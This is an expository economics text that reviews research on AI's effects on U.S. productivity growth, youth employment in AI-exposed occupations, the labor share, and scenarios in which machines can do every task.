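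In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent improvement probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase" (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just reduced its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000 while the economy kept growing, so each worker must have been producing more. He estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, but cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend.

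Later data have weakened Brynjolfsson's case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now puts productivity growth at 2.3% in 2025, down from 3.2% in 2024, and at 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Those rates are good, but they don't look like a take-off that began in 2025. Brynjolfsson also described a "small cohort of power users" who automate whole workflows with AI agents, while many businesses make only minimal use of AI. Carollo and colleagues likewise find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Under the J-curve theory, this looks more like an economy still in the investment phase.

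Rock explains the recent growth differently. He told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to appear. If so, chapter 1 was right about machine learning, the technology it was written about. His explanation also fits the seven-year lag for computers and is compatible with the Federal Reserve paper, which rules out only generative AI as the likely source. But nobody has shown that the firms that adopted machine learning early account for the acceleration.

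### Acemoglu's low estimate

Even if AI's contribution is still to come, it might be modest. Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably change within the decade, about 4.6%, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 14.4%. He based the cost saving partly on the customer-support study. This makes sense as accounting, because even an impressive tool can't add much to national output by making a small part of the economy somewhat cheaper.

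The result depends almost entirely on the two inputs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that Aghion and Simon Bunel made in the same year using the same formula. Their median estimate was about 0.68 points a year, roughly ten times his, because they assumed that AI would affect more tasks and save more on each.

We can't tell from current statistics who is right. An effect as small as Acemoglu's would be hard to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the data, and the larger one might not have appeared yet. His estimate looks easier to challenge on its inputs, which he took from early studies of tools that helped people with single tasks. AI agents that complete whole projects could increase both the number of affected tasks and the saving on each. On the other hand, his formula leaves out the reorganization costs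 that chapter 1 emphasized.

### Slow tasks limit the whole

Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold back everything else, which is another reason for caution, separate from delay.

Suppose making a product takes two essential tasks, each using half the time. If AI makes one of them ten times faster, the total time falls by 45%, and output rises by a factor of about 1.8. If AI makes that task instant, output only doubles, and any further gain has to come from the other task.

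The same thing happens across an economy. As a sector becomes more productive, its prices fall, and if people don't buy much more of what it makes, it shrinks as a share of spending. Sectors with slower productivity growth then matter more for overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Aghion and colleagues point to computing, where speeds had risen by a factor of about 100 billion since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth.

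Benjamin Jones, one of the three, applied the idea to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), his chapter for the 2026 volume. He considers a laboratory that spends a third of its fixed budget on machines and materials and the rest on people. In his main example the tasks are strong complements, so slow ones hold back the whole project.

Making the machines infinitely productive speeds up research by a factor of only 2.25. Machine tasks had been responsible for a third of what was holding progress back, and removing them gives a factor of 1.5. The third of the budget that paid for machines can now pay for people, which gives another factor of 1.5. Jones gets much larger numbers only when AI also takes over tasks from human researchers:

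| What infinitely productive AI does | Research speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Half of the existing machine tasks | 1.44 |
| All of the existing machine tasks | 2.25 |
| All of them, plus 25% of human tasks | 4 |
| All of them, plus 90% of human tasks | 225 |

For research to become ten times faster, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of human researchers' tasks, however well it did them. The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than its skill at each one. Jones expects the effect to vary by field: it could be enormous in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest in drug development, where much of the work is running experiments.

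The figures depend on how strongly tasks hold each other back. Jones takes his value from research with Mohammad Ahmadpoor covering hundreds of scientific and technological fields, but that study measured how differences among people on a team affect the result, and machines may not combine with people in quite the same way. Jones also points to regression analysis. Computers do in a minute calculations that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

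Faster research must then pass through the rest of the economy, where slow sectors limit growth again. Charles Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". Once firms reorganize and the lag that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson described is over, they would gain from the tasks that AI can already do, but growth would still be limited by the tasks it can't. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that the vast majority of these weak links must be automated before growth accelerates, which will delay the large gains.

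## Did AI displace workers in the way the volume described?

American employers have not cut jobs on a large scale since ChatGPT's release, but they have been hiring fewer young people into occupations where AI can do much of the work. Chapter 8 of the 2019 volume explains how that could happen. However, much of the evidence economists had at the time came from factory robots, while the jobs now most exposed to AI are in offices. The chapter's main reason for optimism was that new tasks for people would keep appearing, but that reason no longer holds if machines can do the new tasks too.

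### Tasks, machines and wages

Chapter 8 first circulated as a working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*. In the simplest version of their task-based model, the labor share (the part of output paid to workers) equals the fraction of tasks that people do.

Suppose there are 100 tasks of equal value and people do 60 of them, so the labor share is 60%. If machines take over 10 of those 60 tasks, the labor share falls to 50%, which is the displacement effect. Output must then rise by 20% for workers as a group to earn as much as before, since 50% of 120 equals 60% of 100.

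Output does rise, because firms automate only where machines are cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the productivity effect, and it increases demand for people in the tasks they still do. But for output to rise 20%, machines would have to do the ten tasks at about one-sixth of the old cost, assuming each task keeps an equal share of spending and nothing else changes. Workers do worse when automation saves less. If machines were only 30% cheaper than people, output would rise by less than 4% and total wages would fall by about 14%.

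Automation also makes capital more profitable, so firms accumulate more of it, which raises output and wages further. In this simple version, though, neither cheaper production nor extra capital brings the labor share back up. Raising it requires new tasks that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. With 5 such tasks, people do 55 out of 105, and the labor share recovers to about 52%. If none of the old tasks disappeared, getting back to 60% would take 25 new ones, two and a half times as many as the machines took.

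Reinstatement was already weakening before language models arrived. In *Automation and New Tasks*, a follow-up to their chapter, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) attributed three decades of slower US employment growth to weaker reinstatement, slower productivity growth, and faster displacement, especially in manufacturing. Agrawal and colleagues, who edited the 2019 volume, wrote in their working paper on jobs that machine learning had so far produced few tangible examples of new tasks, and that they couldn't assess AI's net effect on labor even in the short run.

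In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, chapter 10 of the volume, Bessen (2019) worked out how much demand must grow for automation to add jobs in an industry. If productivity doubles and the price halves, employment grows only if customers buy more than twice as much.

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cotton cloth, so the industry needed more than three times as much labor. Later, most people had all the cloth they wanted, so lower prices no longer led them to buy much more. The number of production workers in the industry that wove cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although trade caused some of that loss.

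By this logic, AI could increase employment in one occupation and reduce it in another, depending on the unmet demand for what each produces. But Bessen modeled technology that makes workers more productive, and he considered it rare for technology to replace them completely. His argument applies better to an assistant that helps a programmer than to an agent that writes the whole program.

### Who was expected to lose

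Robots mostly hurt factory workers. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labor markets and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

Sachs (2019), in *R&D, Structural Transformation, and the Distribution of Income*, ranked parts of the economy by how much expertise their work requires and how predictable it is. He argued that automation spreads from low-skilled, predictable tasks to more skilled, less predictable ones. Between 1987 and the mid-2010s, the labor share fell from 61.7% to 48.9% in farming, mining, construction and manufacturing. It rose in professional services, which he considered the hardest to automate.

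Language models can draft a contract or write a program but can't clean a hotel room, which is close to the reverse of Sachs's order. He deserves some credit, though, for expecting AI to change the pattern. He predicted that it would shift income from medium- and high-skilled workers to the owners of business capital, and thought that the falling pay of workers whose jobs were automated might "soon be felt by a much wider swath of workers".

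The editors were more accurate about which occupations were at risk. Agrawal and colleagues expected the worst effects in jobs whose core skill is prediction, and gave the example of executive assistants who draft replies to routine email for someone else to approve. Software that predicts the reply does that whole task. In eight other occupations where workers answer routine letters, including bank tellers and legal secretaries, they thought workers might use the same software but still decide what to send.

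Clerical workers also stand out in the 2026 volume. Manning and Aguirre's chapter combines workers' exposure to AI with an index of how well they could adapt to losing their jobs. Agrawal and colleagues report in the introduction that the two tend to rise together, so many of the most exposed workers are also well placed to find other work. But 7.2 million people, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, have high exposure and low capacity to adapt. This figure measures vulnerability and doesn't show that any of them have lost work.

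### Fewer young people hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched evidence on employment, uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings from "GPTs are GPTs".

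Overall employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations, so these firms did not see mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). The same gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

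The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising in occupations where they use it mainly to help with their own work. This pattern fits chapter 8, since it is what one would expect if the losses come from displacement.

Other details fit chapter 8's basic model less well. In that model, wages adjust until everyone has work, so a fall in demand for labor lowers pay. At ADP's clients, base pay has hardly changed, and the adjustment has come through hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate than before. The model also doesn't explain why age should matter, because it includes only tasks, labor and capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates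 have to offer, and complements knowledge that comes from experience.

The researchers call their results descriptive, and how much of the gap AI caused is uncertain. The most serious problem is that exposed occupations employ more graduates. Controlling for education reduces the estimated decline in the most exposed group, relative to the least exposed, from 18% to 9%. The smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect if something else hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI hurts graduates because it can do what they learned at college, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate.

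The timing also complicates attributing the decline to AI. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose sharply relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic and was already falling back before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But by then relative employment had only returned to its 2018–2019 level, and it has since dropped about 17 percentage points below that. The end of a temporary boom can't explain this later drop. Higher interest rates don't explain it well either, since controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

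In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasized a 13% decline after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. They now lead with the unadjusted gap and report that the firm-adjusted estimates are more sensitive to how they process the data.

### Why other studies find less

Studies of whole workforces have found very little effect from AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They estimated the effect of chatbots using differences in employers' policies on them. They found no significant change in earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%.

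*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported that AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022, so the total shortfall is about 1% of the sample's jobs, which is easy to miss in an average. The Danish results also stop in 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

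The studies also compare different things. Comparing the pay and hours of people who already have jobs can miss the jobs that employers never created. If firms without chatbots are also hiring less because they expect to adopt AI soon, a comparison with them will understate the effect. An executive who hires two graduates instead of three may not attribute the change to AI. Comparing occupations, as the ADP study does, avoids these problems but also picks up the effects of other changes in those occupations, including remote work.

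The discrepancy with American census data is harder to explain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which is small enough to be due to chance. Both sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Some young people may have found similar work at employers outside the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms. There is good evidence of a decline for young workers in white-collar industries, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

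### Labor's share of income

Labor's share of output outside farming fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was about 65% in the early 1950s. The share had already set a record low of 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, but the government revised the data in September, so the two quarterly figures aren't strictly comparable.

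Displacement should push it in this direction, but AI can't have caused most of the fall. The decline has been under way since about 2000, and Sachs listed growing monopoly power, weaker unions and foreign trade as possible causes besides automation. He thought automation was the most important, but he was writing about machines and software that came before generative AI.

The missing young workers are also too few to change the labor share much. If about 1% of jobs have disappeared and output hasn't changed, the labor share would be roughly half a percentage point lower, or less, since young workers earn less than average. AI could be reducing the labor share in other ways, such as by holding down raises or increasing the profits of companies that sell AI. Hiring Lab thinks AI may be shifting gains from workers to investors, but notes that total factor productivity growth slowed from 1.5%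 in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025. This suggests that spending on equipment and software, including AI, contributed more to recent growth than any gains in efficiency did.

### If machines can do every task

Reinstatement requires new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Artificial general intelligence could, by definition, do both the old tasks and the new ones, so the effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo relied on to restore the labor share would disappear.

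Korinek was already considering AI's effects on workers in 2017. His chapter with Stiglitz argued that technological progress can make everyone better off if the winners compensate the losers, but that workers may be worse off without that compensation. The chapter ends by discussing superhuman AI, which has since become the focus of Korinek's work.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines learn to do increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex people's tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, people never run out of work and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do all of the tasks and wages collapse. Wages can also fall well before that if automation outpaces investment and too many people crowd into the remaining tasks. The paper uses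 chapter 8's model but treats the supply of human tasks as an open question.

In *We Won't Be Missed*, his chapter in the 2026 volume, Restrepo assumes that computers can perform all economically valuable work at some finite cost and that computing power keeps growing. He separates essential work, without which growth would stall, from accessory work, which the economy could do without. In his model, computers eventually take over all the essential work. People may keep some of the accessory work, but their wages approach the cost of the computing needed to replicate what they do, because no employer would pay more.

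As Agrawal and colleagues note, the labor share approaches zero even if people keep some economic role. Suppose all human work is worth as much as 100 units of computing, and the economy also has 100 units of computing. Labor then earns half of all income. If computing grows to 9,900 units, labor earns 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen. Restrepo's result is therefore a prediction about how income is divided, and doesn't by itself imply that workers become poorer than they are today.

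A collapse in labor's share of income depends heavily on machines doing all the essential work. In the 2019 volume, Aghion and colleagues found conditions under which capital's share stays well below 100% even when automation is nearly complete. This happens because of Baumol's cost disease, in which spending shifts toward whatever machines can't make, so the people who provide it keep a substantial share of income. In their model, automating the last 1% of tasks can affect labor's share more than automating the previous 50%.

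The best objection to Restrepo is that some of those last tasks may be impossible to automate because customers want a person, even if a computer might teach a child or comfort a patient just as well. Restrepo could answer that this work is accessory, since growth doesn't depend on it. Even then, if people spend a steady part of their growing incomes on the company and attention of other people, the labor share will settle well above zero. Nobody knows how strong that preference is, since no society has been rich enough, or had good enough machines, to test it.

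Governments would run short of revenue long before the labor share reached zero, because they rely heavily on taxing wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter of the 2026 volume, Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose shifting first to consumption taxes, which still raise money when people live on income from capital. Those taxes would fail too if AI systems came to use most of the economy's resources, because human consumption would then be a small part of the total. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing resource, where taking more now leaves less to take later.
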